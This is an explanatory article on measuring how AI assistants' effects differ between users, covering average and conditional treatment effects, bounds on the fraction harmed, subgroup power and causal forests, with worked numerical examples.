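# How the Effects of AI Assistants Differ Between Users: Who Benefits and Who Is Harmed

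## How an AI assistant can help some users and harm others

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as an AI assistant was introduced in stages. It found that access to the assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work, while the most experienced and most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

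Here, an AI assistant is a program that produces text in response to what people write or do, such as a chatbot that keeps someone company, a tool that drafts replies for a support agent, or an adviser for a small shop owner. Researchers who measure how these assistants affect people usually report an average first. Many then ask for whom the effect is larger, smaller or opposite. Statisticians call these differences heterogeneous treatment effects. The "treatment" is whatever the researchers give to some people and withhold from others. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, reviewed trials of AI tools in programming and medicine and found uneven effects in every field covered.

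### One person, everyone, and a group

On a measure such as issues resolved per hour, a support agent has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the assistant and Y(0) over the same period without it. The individual effect is the difference, Y(1) - Y(0). If the agent would resolve 3 issues an hour with the assistant and 2.5 without it, the individual effect is +0.5. Each effect is specific to one measure, so the same person can gain on one and lose on another, as the most skilled agents did when they gained speed but lost quality.

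Nobody ever observes both potential outcomes for the same person. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and notes that comparing identical twins would get around it only if nothing except genes affected the outcome. Letting the same person try both conditions in turn does not solve the problem either. Another textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), gives the example of someone who takes an aspirin and loses a headache that might have gone anyway. To find out whether the aspirin worked, we would have to observe the same evening without it, and an earlier evening is a substitute only if nothing else has changed since.

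The notation also rests on two assumptions. The first is that the treatment is the same for everyone who receives it, but an assistant with a new underlying model or a warmer manner may well be a different treatment. The second is that a person's outcome does not depend on who else has the assistant, which is false when students pass a chatbot's answers to classmates.

The average treatment effect is easier to estimate than individual effects. It is E[Y(1) - Y(0)], where E is the mean across everyone studied. If researchers randomly assign the assistant, the two groups are alike on average, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average treatment effect even though every individual effect remains unknown.

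Random assignment matters because comparing people who choose to use a chatbot with people who don't can give a misleading estimate of its effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates 500 patients and a treatment that harms them slightly, by about 0.5 points on average. An imaginary doctor who foresees every individual effect treats only the patients whom the treatment won't harm, and they end up 2.17 points ahead of the untreated patients. A second doctor tosses a coin to decide whom to treat and gets a difference of -0.55, close to the true average effect. People who decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot are more like the first doctor, since they have some idea of whether it suits them.

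The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the same mean within a group:

E[Y(1) - Y(0) | X = x]

The bar means "among people for whom". X is a characteristic, such as time in the job, and x is one of its values, such as less than a year. If everyone belongs to exactly one group, the average treatment effect is the average of the groups' CATEs, weighted by group size.

Suppose that 1,000 people use an assistant, and that it raises the wellbeing of 900 of them by 2 points and lowers that of the other 100 by 8. The average treatment effect is (900 × 2 - 100 × 8) / 1,000 = +1.0. A trial would be right to report an average benefit, but one user in ten would lose four times as much as each of the others gained. The average would also be +1.0 if every user had gained 1 point. An average can even be positive when most people lose. If 400 users gain 5 points and 600 lose 2, it is +0.8.

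Whether CATEs reveal the harm depends on the choice of X. If the 100 harmed users are exactly those who live alone, the CATE is -8 for people who live alone and +2 for everyone else. If the same share of men and women are harmed, the CATE is +1.0 for both sexes, and a researcher who looks only at sex will miss the harm. Real characteristics tend to identify the harmed users only partly. Suppose a questionnaire selects 200 people, including 80 of the 100 harmed. The CATE in that group is (120 × 2 - 80 × 8) / 200 = -2.0, and among the other 800 people it is +1.75. The assistant harms the selected group on average, but 120 of its members benefit, and 20 people outside the group are harmed. Because a CATE is an average, it does not show how the assistant affects any one member of a group. It also does not determine the fraction harmed, which is the share of people whose outcome is worse with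 the assistant than it would have been without it. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that data usually give only an upper and a lower limit for this fraction.

### Lonely, lonelier, and lonelier because of the assistant

Much of the confusion about harmed users comes from treating three findings as one. A group may be worse off to begin with, its outcomes may worsen while it uses the assistant, or the assistant itself may make it worse off. Lonely chatbot users can fit any of these descriptions, as some invented scores show. Higher scores mean more loneliness, so a positive effect is a harm.

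| Lonely users who are... | At the start | After a month with the chatbot | After the same month without it | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worse off to begin with | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| getting worse while they use it | 60 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| worse off because of it | 60 | 66 | 60 | +6 |
| improving, but less than they would have | 60 | 55 | 50 | +5 |

A single survey showing that chatbot users are lonelier than other people is consistent with every row, because the users may have been lonelier before they started using the chatbot. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives a well-known example of how misleading such comparisons can be, using data on a job training programme. Participants earned about 8,500 dollars less than the comparison group, but after adjustment for their background, including past earnings, the estimate became a gain of about 1,070 dollars. The bias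 can also make a programme look better than it is. Bajwa, Hunter and Das (2026), in *Actionable Insights from Observational Data*, studied a US school district that let any middle-school pupil opt in to advanced English classes. Higher-achieving pupils tended to enrol, so a simple comparison of later test scores would have overstated the classes' effect.

Following the same users over time is of limited help because it supplies only the first two columns of the table, which cannot distinguish the second row from the third. People often turn to a chatbot when something has gone wrong, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city, so their loneliness might have risen that month anyway. The users in the fourth row are the most troubling case, because they feel better and have no reason to complain, but have still lost something.

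Only a comparison with the third column, the scores users would have had without the chatbot, can show harm. Nobody can observe those scores for people who had the chatbot, so the best substitute is the scores of a randomly chosen group who didn't. The distinction also matters in practice, because users in the second row may badly need help that taking the chatbot away would not provide.

### Moderators, and when to measure them

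A person's baseline is their measured state before the study changes their access to the assistant. If the size or sign of the assistant's effect varies with a characteristic measured beforehand, that characteristic is a moderator. For example, baseline loneliness is a moderator if a chatbot affects lonely people differently from others. Loneliness need not be the cause of the difference. Lonely people may also be older or in poorer health, and their age or health may be the cause.

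The timing in that definition is essential because an assistant can change the characteristic that researchers use to sort people. Suppose 100 people get a chatbot and 100 do not. In each group, 50 people are lonely at baseline and have a wellbeing score of 40, and the other 50 are not lonely and score 60. The chatbot has no effect on the people who were already lonely, but it makes 25 of the others lonely and lowers their scores to 50. If researchers sort people by baseline loneliness, they correctly find an average effect of 0 for the lonely group and -5 for the rest.

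But suppose the researchers ask about loneliness only at the end. Among those with the chatbot, 75 people report being lonely, and their mean wellbeing score is 43.3, because the 25 who became lonely during the study are better off than the 50 who were lonely all along. Among those without it, 50 people report being lonely, with a mean of 40. The chatbot therefore appears to raise the wellbeing of lonely people by 3.3 points. People who are not lonely at the end score 60 with or without it. The analysis shows a benefit that nobody received and misses the chatbot's only effect, which was to harm the 25 people who became lonely. This error is called post-treatment bias.

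Measuring first also has a drawback, which Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023) analyse in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. A question can prime people, meaning that it changes how they respond to what comes next. Their example is a survey experiment in Kenya's Rift Valley on whether campaign speeches about land win over voters who feel insecure about their own land. Asking about land rights before the speech puts the subject on voters' minds, but if the question comes afterwards, the speech may influence their answers. A questionnaire about isolation, filled in just before someone's first conversation with a chatbot, could plausibly prime them in a similar way.

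As a precaution, researchers can ask in a separate survey some time earlier. Blackwell and colleagues cite comparisons from political science in which the estimates were much the same whether researchers asked just before the treatment or in an earlier survey, but they caution that priming could still occur in other experiments. Where an employer or school already has records of past performance, researchers can mostly avoid the problem because they don't need to ask.

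### Access is not use

Researchers who offer people an assistant can seldom make them use it. Lobentanzer describes a trial of AI tools that draft doctors' notes, in which about 15% of the physicians who received a tool never used it.

The effect of access, or intention-to-treat effect, is the effect of being offered the assistant, whether or not the person uses it. The effect of use, or local average treatment effect, is the effect of using the assistant among people who use it because it was offered. For example, researchers might offer an assistant to 1,000 randomly chosen people, half of whom use it. If each user gains 4 points and the other 500 people gain nothing, the effect of access is 2 points, the mean gain across everyone offered the assistant. Dividing this by the share who used it gives the effect of use, 2 / 0.5 = 4 points.

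Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report both benefits and harms from a four-week experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The company gave 2,895 of 5,940 customer service agents, chosen at random, an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Access raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and the share of chats in which agents used a suggestion by 22.8 percentage points. Dividing 0.042 by 0.228 gives 0.184 points, the effect of going from never using suggestions to using them in every chat.

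The division is valid only if the offer has no effect on people who ignore it. Ni and colleagues checked this among agents who had access but never used a suggestion, and found no significant change in their results. Even then, the estimated effect of use applies only to people who used the assistant because it was offered, and not to those who declined, some of whom may have declined because they expected no benefit.

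Access to an assistant can help one group more than another just because more of that group uses it, even if using it helps everyone equally. If using the assistant improves everyone's results by 4 points, but half of the novices and only a tenth of the experts use it, the average effect of access is 2 points for novices and 0.4 for experts. Something like this may have happened at Alibaba, where agents with lower past ratings used the suggestions more. An employer about to give everyone the assistant needs to know the effect of access, while a worker deciding whether to use it is better served by knowing the effect of use.

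### Four characteristics that recur

Skill, loneliness, usage intensity and prior circumstances come up again and again in the evidence on who gains and who loses.

Skill could matter in either direction. An assistant may pass on to novices what abler colleagues already know, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested in the 2023 version of their study, or it may most help people who are good at working with AI, as *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) proposes. A lonely person may find company in a chatbot that nobody else is providing, or may come to depend on it and see less of other people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial that measured loneliness, dependence and contact with people together. Usage intensity, meaning how much a person chooses to use the assistant in time or messages, might matter because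 ten minutes a day displaces very little, while three hours can displace sleep or time with friends. But people choose how much to use it for reasons that also affect how they fare, so comparing heavy and light users is a poor way to measure the effect of use. Prior circumstances, such as savings, schooling or the state of a business, limit what someone can do with good advice and affect how much bad advice harms them. In the Kenyan experiment behind *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses were already struggling did nearly 10% worse because of an AI adviser.

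## What an average result can and cannot reveal about harmed users

Suppose a college gives an AI tutor to a random half of its students. In the exam, 70% of the students with the tutor pass, compared with 60% of those without it. The tutor has raised the pass rate by 10 percentage points. It may have helped 10% of students to pass and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 40% to pass and caused another 30% to fail. The trial cannot show which of these happened, however many students take part.

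The college sees only one of each student's two potential outcomes. As Fan and Park (2009) explain in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, the people with and without a treatment are two separate random samples, which contain no information about how the two outcomes are related in the same person. In Kallus's example from website testing, half of the users shown the old page click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of all users to click and stopped the other half from clicking.

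### Limits on the fraction harmed

Simple arithmetic still limits the fraction of students harmed to a range. Each student would pass either way, pass only with the tutor, pass only without it, or fail either way. The tutor harms the students who would pass only without it.

The pass rate without the tutor is the share who pass regardless plus the fraction harmed. The pass rate with it is the share who pass regardless plus the fraction helped. Subtracting one from the other shows that the fraction harmed minus the fraction helped is 60% - 70% = -10%. Since the fraction helped can't be negative, the fraction harmed must be at least the fall in the pass rate, if there is one. There is also an upper limit. Every harmed student would pass without the tutor, so there can't be more of them than the 60% who do. Every harmed student fails with the tutor, so there can't be more of them than the 30%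 who do. In general:

max(0, P(good without) - P(good with)) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(P(good without), P(bad with))

Here the limits are 0% and 30%, and both extremes fit the trial's results exactly:

| | Pass regardless | Pass only with the tutor | Pass only without it | Fail regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmed | 60% | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Most harmed | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0% |

Measuring something about the students beforehand can narrow the range. Suppose that half of them had struggled in an earlier course, and that their pass rate rises from 50% to 80%. The other half had done well, and their pass rate falls from 70% to 60%. The overall rates are still 60% and 70%. The fraction harmed is between 0% and 20% among the students who had struggled, and between 10% and 40% among those who had done well. Averaging the two groups gives a range of 5% to 30% for the whole college, so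 the tutor must have harmed at least 5% of the students, which the overall result could not show.

The upper limit on the share of students harmed has not changed, but grouping students by a characteristic that predicts outcomes well can lower it. Suppose half of the students pass with or without the tutor, and the tutor raises the pass rate of the other half from 20% to 40%. The overall pass rate again rises from 60% to 70%. The tutor can't have harmed anyone in the first half. In the second half, it can have harmed at most the 20% who would have passed without it, so the upper limit for the whole college is 10%.

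Kallus proved that these limits are the tightest that the data alone can support, and applied them to a French trial of job counselling. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. The lower limit on the fraction of jobseekers harmed was zero when calculated without any information about them, but above zero, even after allowing for chance, when the calculation included their background characteristics. The switch must therefore have harmed some of them.

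For outcomes measured as scores, Fan and Park derived limits on the fraction of people harmed by comparing the two groups at every possible threshold. If 20% of people score below 40 with an assistant and 12% do without it, at least 8% must have dropped below 40 because of it. The largest gap across all thresholds is the lower limit on the fraction harmed. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, showed that the published limits were not the tightest possible for scales with separate steps, such as star ratings. The range between the limits can be very wide. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) used the method and could conclude only that between 28% and 96% of borrowers benefited.

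Researchers can narrow the range only by assuming something they can't test. In *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) use assumptions about the correlation between a person's two outcomes. If students who would pass without the tutor are at least as likely as the others to pass with it, the upper limit on the share harmed becomes P(good without) × P(bad with). For the college, this is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% instead of 30%. If the correlation is also no higher than 0.5, their formula gives a lower limit of about 7%, even though the average effect is positive.

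Wu and colleagues consider a positive correlation plausible in medicine, because a patient's general health affects both outcomes. This assumption is less safe for AI assistants. A tutor that helps weak students and distracts strong ones lowers the correlation and could make it negative. The assumption is therefore most doubtful when an assistant harms people who were doing well.

*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through some intermediate change. For example, a chatbot might comfort people directly but harm them by reducing their contact with friends. In the paper's own example, each of two pathways harms half of the population, but the other pathway always offsets the harm, so nobody is worse off overall. Estimating limits on the harm from each pathway requires assumptions that a randomised trial can't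 guarantee, because a trial of a chatbot wouldn't randomly assign how much people see their friends.

### Counting harmed people or adding up harm

Some statisticians doubt that the fraction harmed is a good guide to decisions. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three options for patients with tuberculosis: no treatment, weak antibiotics and strong antibiotics. Moving from no treatment to strong antibiotics helps at least as many patients as it harms, and so does moving from strong antibiotics to weak ones. Yet moving from no treatment to weak antibiotics harms at least two-thirds of patients. Someone who accepted every change that helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. This can happen because the count ignores how much each person gains or loses. Sawant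 and Stensrud prefer to give each outcome a value, which can treat death as far worse than nausea, and to choose the option with the highest average.

That approach avoids the circularity, but it depends only on how many people end up with each outcome. It therefore gives the same result for a website change that affects nobody and one that attracts half of the users and puts off the other half. People who think that harming one user needs more justification than failing to benefit another will still want to know the fraction harmed.

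*Treatment Effect Risk* (2022), also by Kallus, accounts for the size of losses by using the average effect among the worst-affected share of people. The tutor harmed at least 5% of students at the college, so at least half of the worst-affected tenth failed because of it.

### Why harm to a small group is hard to detect

The 5% in the college example depends on the fall from 70% to 60% among the stronger students being a real effect. In an actual trial, a fall like this might be due to chance, which affects the results for a subgroup more than the overall result.

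The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. By convention, researchers call an estimate statistically significant if it is about two standard errors or more from zero. Suppose N people take part in a trial, half of them with the assistant, and σ is the standard deviation of their outcomes. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, compares the standard error of the average effect with that of an interaction, the difference between the effects in two groups. If each group is half of the sample, the interaction compares four sets of N/4 people instead of two sets of N/2:

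Average effect: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Interaction: √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

When a trial compares an assistant's effect in two equal-sized groups, the difference between the effects, called an interaction, has twice the standard error of the average effect. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many people. If the interaction is half as large, as when one group gains 25 points and the other 15, it takes sixteen times as many. A trial with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, would have only a 10% chance of detecting that interaction. Gelman notes that statistically significant estimates of the interaction would exaggerate its size more than threefold on average.

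The factor of sixteen does not apply when an assistant helps one half of its users and harms the other. If the effects are +6 and -2, the average effect is 2 and the interaction (the difference between the two effects) is 8. Whenever two equal halves have effects of opposite sign, the interaction is more than twice the average effect, so a trial large enough to detect the average effect can also detect the interaction.

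A trial measures effects less precisely in small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the sample, the standard error of its effect is √10, or about 3.2, times the standard error for the whole sample. Suppose 1,000 people join a trial of a chatbot and 100 of them live alone. The chatbot lowers the wellbeing of the 100 who live alone by 2 points and raises that of the other 900 by 2, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The average effect is +1.6 with a standard error of 0.63, and the trial has about a 72% chance of detecting it. The effect on people who live alone is -2 with a standard error of 2, and the chance of detecting it is about 17%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 7,800 people, or a trial that deliberately recruited about 800 who live alone, and some severe harms are too rare for any trial to detect.

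If this trial found no significant effect on people who live alone, that would not be evidence that the chatbot was safe for them. A typical 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about -6 to +2. That range includes zero, but also a loss three times the true one. The interval would be evidence of safety if it excluded every loss large enough to matter. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* similarly notes that trials rarely have enough participants to test whether groups differ, so a non-significant result on such a test can give a false sense that the treatment works alike for everyone.

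Testing more groups makes false alarms more likely. If an assistant affects nobody and researchers run 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 - 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, but in the chatbot trial, that would cut the chance of detecting the real harm to people who live alone from 17% to about 2%.

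Choosing a few groups in advance is a better remedy. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, recommends that researchers list the groups they examined and state which ones they had planned to examine. It also recommends testing whether the effects differ between groups. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another simply because the first group has more people. In one survey the guide cites, 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, but only 42% of those tested whether the effects differed.

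### Percentages, scales and ceilings

Two groups can benefit equally in absolute terms but unequally in percentage terms. If an assistant helps every support agent resolve one more issue an hour, a novice who goes from 2 to 3 gains 50% and an expert who goes from 4 to 5 gains 25%. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) presents an economic model in which AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. It cites as support the finding that an assistant raised the output of the least skilled customer-support agents by 35% and that of the most skilled by almost nothing. But if the assistant had added the same amount to everyone's output, an expert who produced twice as much as a novice would still have gained about 17%. The near-zero gain therefore suggests that the experts benefited less in absolute terms too.

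Proportions add a further complication because they can't exceed 100%. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, discuss a British trial of ultrasound scans for babies with suspected hip problems. Scans reduced the share who went on to have treatment from 97% to 68% where doctors' suspicion was strong, and from 32% to 28% where it was moderate. The two effects clearly differed in percentage points, but their ratios, 0.71 and 0.86, did not differ significantly. The share of babies who avoided treatment rose more than ninefold in the strong-suspicion group, which was impossible in the other group because 68% avoided treatment even without a scan. White and Elbourne advise researchers to choose the measure before seeing the data. They also note that changing the measure can usually remove a difference in how much two groups benefit, but not a difference where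 one group benefits and the other is harmed.

Rating scales have similar limits. Suppose a chatbot would raise everyone's wellbeing by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A user who starts at 5 reports 7, but one who starts at 9 can report only 10 and appears to benefit half as much. The bottom of the scale can hide harm in the same way, since someone who already gives the lowest score can't report feeling worse. Researchers studying very unhappy or lonely people therefore need to check how many of them start at the worst possible score.

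### Regression to the mean

Comparing people before and after they get an assistant can make it seem to affect groups differently even when it has no effect. Suppose 100 people have the same usual loneliness score of 50, but score 60 in a bad month and 40 in a good one, and each month is equally likely to be good or bad. A company gives all of them a chatbot that has no effect. The 50 or so who scored 60 at the start will average about 50 a month later, and so will those who scored 40. The chatbot will seem to have made the first group less lonely and the second group lonelier, but both changes come from normal month-to-month variation.

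Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it occurs whenever researchers sort people by a score that is partly temporary. It can also make a workplace assistant appear to help the weakest performers and hold back the strongest. A randomised control group removes the problem if researchers sort both groups by the same baseline score. People who scored 60 and did not get the chatbot will also average about 50 a month later, so comparing them with those who did gives the correct effect of zero.

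## Finding the affected groups with causal forests

Suppose a company gives an assistant to a random half of its 4,000 support workers, who all work from home. It records each worker's skill, loneliness and wellbeing beforehand, and measures wellbeing again three months later on a scale from 0 to 100. The assistant raises most workers' wellbeing by 4 points. But it lowers wellbeing by 6 points among workers who are both less skilled and lonely, because they now ask the assistant for help instead of their colleagues and miss the conversation. If 40% of workers are less skilled, 40% are lonely, and the two traits are unrelated, the harmed group makes up 16% of the workforce and the average treatment effect is 0.84 × 4 - 0.16 × 6 = +2.4 points.

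The company knows only the average. The simplest way to look for a moderator is a regression with an interaction term:

Y = a + bW + cX + dWX + error

Y is wellbeing at the end, W is 1 for workers with the assistant and 0 for the rest, and X is 1 for workers who were lonely at baseline and 0 for the rest. The regression estimates a, b, c and d. The assistant's effect is b for workers who aren't lonely and b + d for those who are, so d measures how much loneliness changes the effect. If researchers preregister the interaction term, committing to it publicly before they see the data, they run one test and can't pick one with a more favorable result afterwards. This method is hard to improve on for testing a hypothesis they already hold.

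In this trial, though, the regression would give b = 4 and d = -4, so it would estimate zero effect on lonely workers and miss the harm. Adding a second interaction, for skill, helps only partly. The estimate for workers who are both less skilled and lonely becomes -2.4, when the true effect is -6, and workers with just one of the traits appear to gain 1.6 points instead of 4. To get the right answer, researchers need a term for the combination, which they have to think of in advance. With 12 characteristics, there are 66 possible pairs and 220 possible sets of three. A straight line also misses curved relationships. If the least and the most lonely workers both lose while those in between gain, the line can be flat.

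In *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026) simulated 5,000 people and a treatment that worked only for those above average on both of two traits. A linear summary accounted for 40% of the variation in the true effects, and a causal forest accounted for 91%.

Testing every combination of user characteristics would produce many false positives. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, note that medical trials must name their subgroups in advance to avoid this problem, but that this rule makes strong, unexpected differences hard to discover. They designed the causal forest to search across many possible subgroups and still give valid confidence intervals.

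### Growing the trees

A decision tree sorts people into final groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their loneliness score is above 60. An ordinary tree uses questions that separate people with different outcomes, while a causal tree uses questions that separate people whom the assistant affects differently.

To build one tree, the software draws a random subsample, say 2,000 of the 4,000 workers, and divides it at random into two halves of 1,000. It uses the first half to choose the questions. For each possible cut, it estimates the effect on either side by comparing workers with and without the assistant, and calculates a score:

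(n_L × n_R / n_P²) × (τ_L - τ_R)²

Here n_P is the number of workers in the group before the cut, n_L and n_R are the numbers to its left and right, and τ_L and τ_R are the estimated effects on each side. The software makes the cut with the highest score, then repeats the search within each new group.

Ignoring chance errors, separating the 400 lonely workers (effect 0) from the other 600 (effect +4) scores 0.4 × 0.6 × 4² = 3.84. Cutting the lonely workers by skill then separates an effect of -6 from one of +4, which scores 0.4 × 0.6 × 10² = 24. These two cuts isolate the harmed group, even though nobody suggested looking there. The score also depends on group size. A cut that separated 20 of the 1,000 workers, with an estimated effect 12 points below everyone else's, would score only 0.02 × 0.98 × 12² = 2.8.

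Chance usually inflates the difference in effect at the chosen cut, so the estimate from the first half of the subsample is too large on average. The software therefore discards the first-half estimates and calculates the effect in each leaf from the second half, whose outcomes were not used to choose the cuts. Wager and Athey call this property honesty. If the assistant affected everyone equally, the chosen cut might still show a gap of 5 points in the first half, but the expected gap in the second half would be zero.

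The software draws a new sample split for every tree, so each person's data helps to choose cuts in some trees and to estimate effects in others. Wager and Athey give this as their answer to critics who say that sample splitting wastes half of the data. Each tree still has only half of its subsample for finding a small harmed group.

### Weighting the neighbours

A single tree depends heavily on which people are in its subsample, so the software grows hundreds or thousands. It also considers only a random selection of characteristics at each cut, which keeps the trees from being alike. In *Generalized Random Forests*, Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016) use the trees to decide who counts as similar to the person of interest. In each tree, the people in that person's leaf share one unit of weight equally, and everyone else gets none. Each person's final weight is their average weight across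 all trees.

Suppose a forest has only three trees and we want an estimate for a worker called Ben. In the first tree, Ben shares a leaf with a colleague and nine others. In the second, the colleague is in a different leaf. In the third, Ben shares a leaf with the colleague and 19 others. The colleague's weight is (1/10 + 0 + 1/20) / 3 = 0.05.

Simpler methods also compare a person with similar people, but they treat every trait as equally relevant, while the forest learns which traits matter. In one of Wager and Athey's simulated randomised trials, with 5,000 people, only two traits changed the effect. When the number of recorded traits rose from two to eight, the mean squared error (the average squared gap between estimated and true effects) fell from 0.04 to 0.03 for the forest but rose from 0.04 to 0.21 for a method that used the 50 nearest people in each arm.

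### The residual-on-residual estimate

With the weights in hand, the forest calculates the effect for people with characteristics x:

τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x) (W̃ᵢ - W̄)(Ỹᵢ - Ȳ) / Σ αᵢ(x) (W̃ᵢ - W̄)²

- Σ means the sum over everyone in the trial, and αᵢ(x) is person i's weight.
- Ỹᵢ is the outcome residual: person i's wellbeing minus the wellbeing that a separate forest predicts from their characteristics, without knowing whether they had the assistant.
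- W̃ᵢ is the treatment residual: 1 or 0 for having the assistant or not, minus the predicted probability of having it.
- W̄ and Ȳ are the weighted averages of the two residuals.

The result is the slope of a line through the neighbours' residuals. The software makes each person's predictions without using that person's data. If a trial assigns the assistant by coin toss, the probability of receiving it doesn't need to be estimated. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026), for instance, fixes it at 0.5. The treatment residual is then +0.5 for people with the assistant and -0.5 for people without it.

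Suppose Ben has four neighbours of equal weight:

| Neighbour | Assistant | Wellbeing | Predicted wellbeing | Ỹ | W̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 58 | 60 | -2 | +0.5 |
| B | Yes | 46 | 50 | -4 | +0.5 |
| C | No | 48 | 44 | +4 | -0.5 |
| D | No | 44 | 42 | +2 | -0.5 |

Both averages, W̄ and Ȳ, are zero. The top of the fraction is (-1 - 2 - 2 - 1) / 4 = -1.5 and the bottom is 0.25, so the estimated effect is -6. A plain comparison of wellbeing would have given 52 - 46 = +6, because the two workers with the assistant happened to have characteristics that predict higher wellbeing.

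In large randomised trials, such chance differences mostly cancel out, so the residuals matter more when people choose the treatment themselves. Athey and colleagues simulated 800 people with ten characteristics, one of which affected both the outcome and the chance of treatment. Using residuals cut the mean squared error from 0.192 to 0.091. In a simulated randomised trial of the same size, it made almost no difference (0.087 with residuals and 0.085 without). If everyone has the same weight, the formula gives an average effect. Bajwa and colleagues used this version to estimate that advanced English classes raised test scores by 0.07 standard deviations.

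### The output for two workers

For the company's trial, the forest might produce these estimates for Ben and a colleague, Amira:

| | Baseline skill (0-100) | Baseline loneliness (0-100) | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 85 | 20 | +3.8 | +2.0 to +5.6 |
| Ben | 25 | 80 | -4.5 | -7.6 to -1.4 |

The company now has evidence that the assistant harms people like Ben on average. It still doesn't know the effect on Ben himself, since the estimate is a CATE. The estimate of -4.5 is closer to zero than the true -6 because some of Ben's neighbours in the forest are workers who benefit. Ben's interval is wider than Amira's because fewer workers resemble him.

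Athey and colleagues calculate these intervals by growing the trees in small batches, each on a random half of the data. If the estimates for Ben vary widely between batches, his estimate depends heavily on who happened to be in the trial, and the interval is wide. The intervals are valid for one person at a time. The lowest of all 4,000 estimates will tend to be too low, and its interval doesn't account for that.

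These are effects of access. Athey and colleagues also provide a version that estimates the effect of use among the neighbours instead of the whole sample. The company could use it to find out whether lonely workers lose more because using the assistant is worse for them, or only because they use it more. The assumptions behind the effect of use still apply.

The main alternatives to causal forests are meta-learners, which estimate the effect with ordinary prediction models. The simplest trains one model on people with the assistant and another on people without it, predicts Ben's wellbeing with each, and subtracts one prediction from the other. Researchers can use any prediction method for this. But each model has its own errors, and these can make the effect appear to differ between people when it doesn't.

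### Testing whether the differences are real

A causal forest will give different users different estimates even if the assistant affects everyone equally, because the data always contain some noise. Researchers can check these estimates for groups of users but not for individuals, because nobody can observe the assistant's effect on a single person.

Chernozhukov, Demirer, Duflo and Fernández-Val (2017), in *Generic machine learning inference on heterogenous treatment effects in randomized experiments*, proposed sorting people by predicted effect and measuring the actual effect in each group, using data that played no part in the predictions. The company could grow the forest on 2,000 workers, use it to predict effects for the other 2,000, and divide those into five groups of 400. If wellbeing has a standard deviation of 10, the standard error in each group is 1 point, and the results might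 be:

| Group, by predicted effect | Mean predicted effect | Measured effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | -3.5 | -2.5 | -4.5 to -0.5 |
| Second | +2.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 to +5.0 |
| Third | +3.8 | +3.5 | +1.5 to +5.5 |
| Fourth | +4.5 | +4.0 | +2.0 to +6.0 |
| Highest fifth | +5.2 | +4.0 | +2.0 to +6.0 |

The measured effect in the lowest group comes from an ordinary comparison of randomly assigned workers, so the evidence of harm no longer depends on the accuracy of the forest's estimates. The differences among the upper four groups could easily be due to chance.

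A calibration test summarises the agreement between predicted and measured effects in two numbers, β₁ and β₂:

Ỹᵢ = β₁ × τ̄ × W̃ᵢ + β₂ × (τ̂(Xᵢ) - τ̄) × W̃ᵢ + error

The residuals are the same as before, τ̂(Xᵢ) is the predicted effect for person i from trees that did not use that person's data, and τ̄ is the mean prediction. If β₁ is 1, the forest's estimate of the average effect is correct. If β₂ is 1, the predicted differences between people are the right size on average. A β₂ of zero means the predictions don't help identify who benefits more, and a value significantly above zero is evidence that the effect varies between people. Estimating β₂ from the five group averages in the table gives about 0.77, so the predicted differences are real but somewhat too large.

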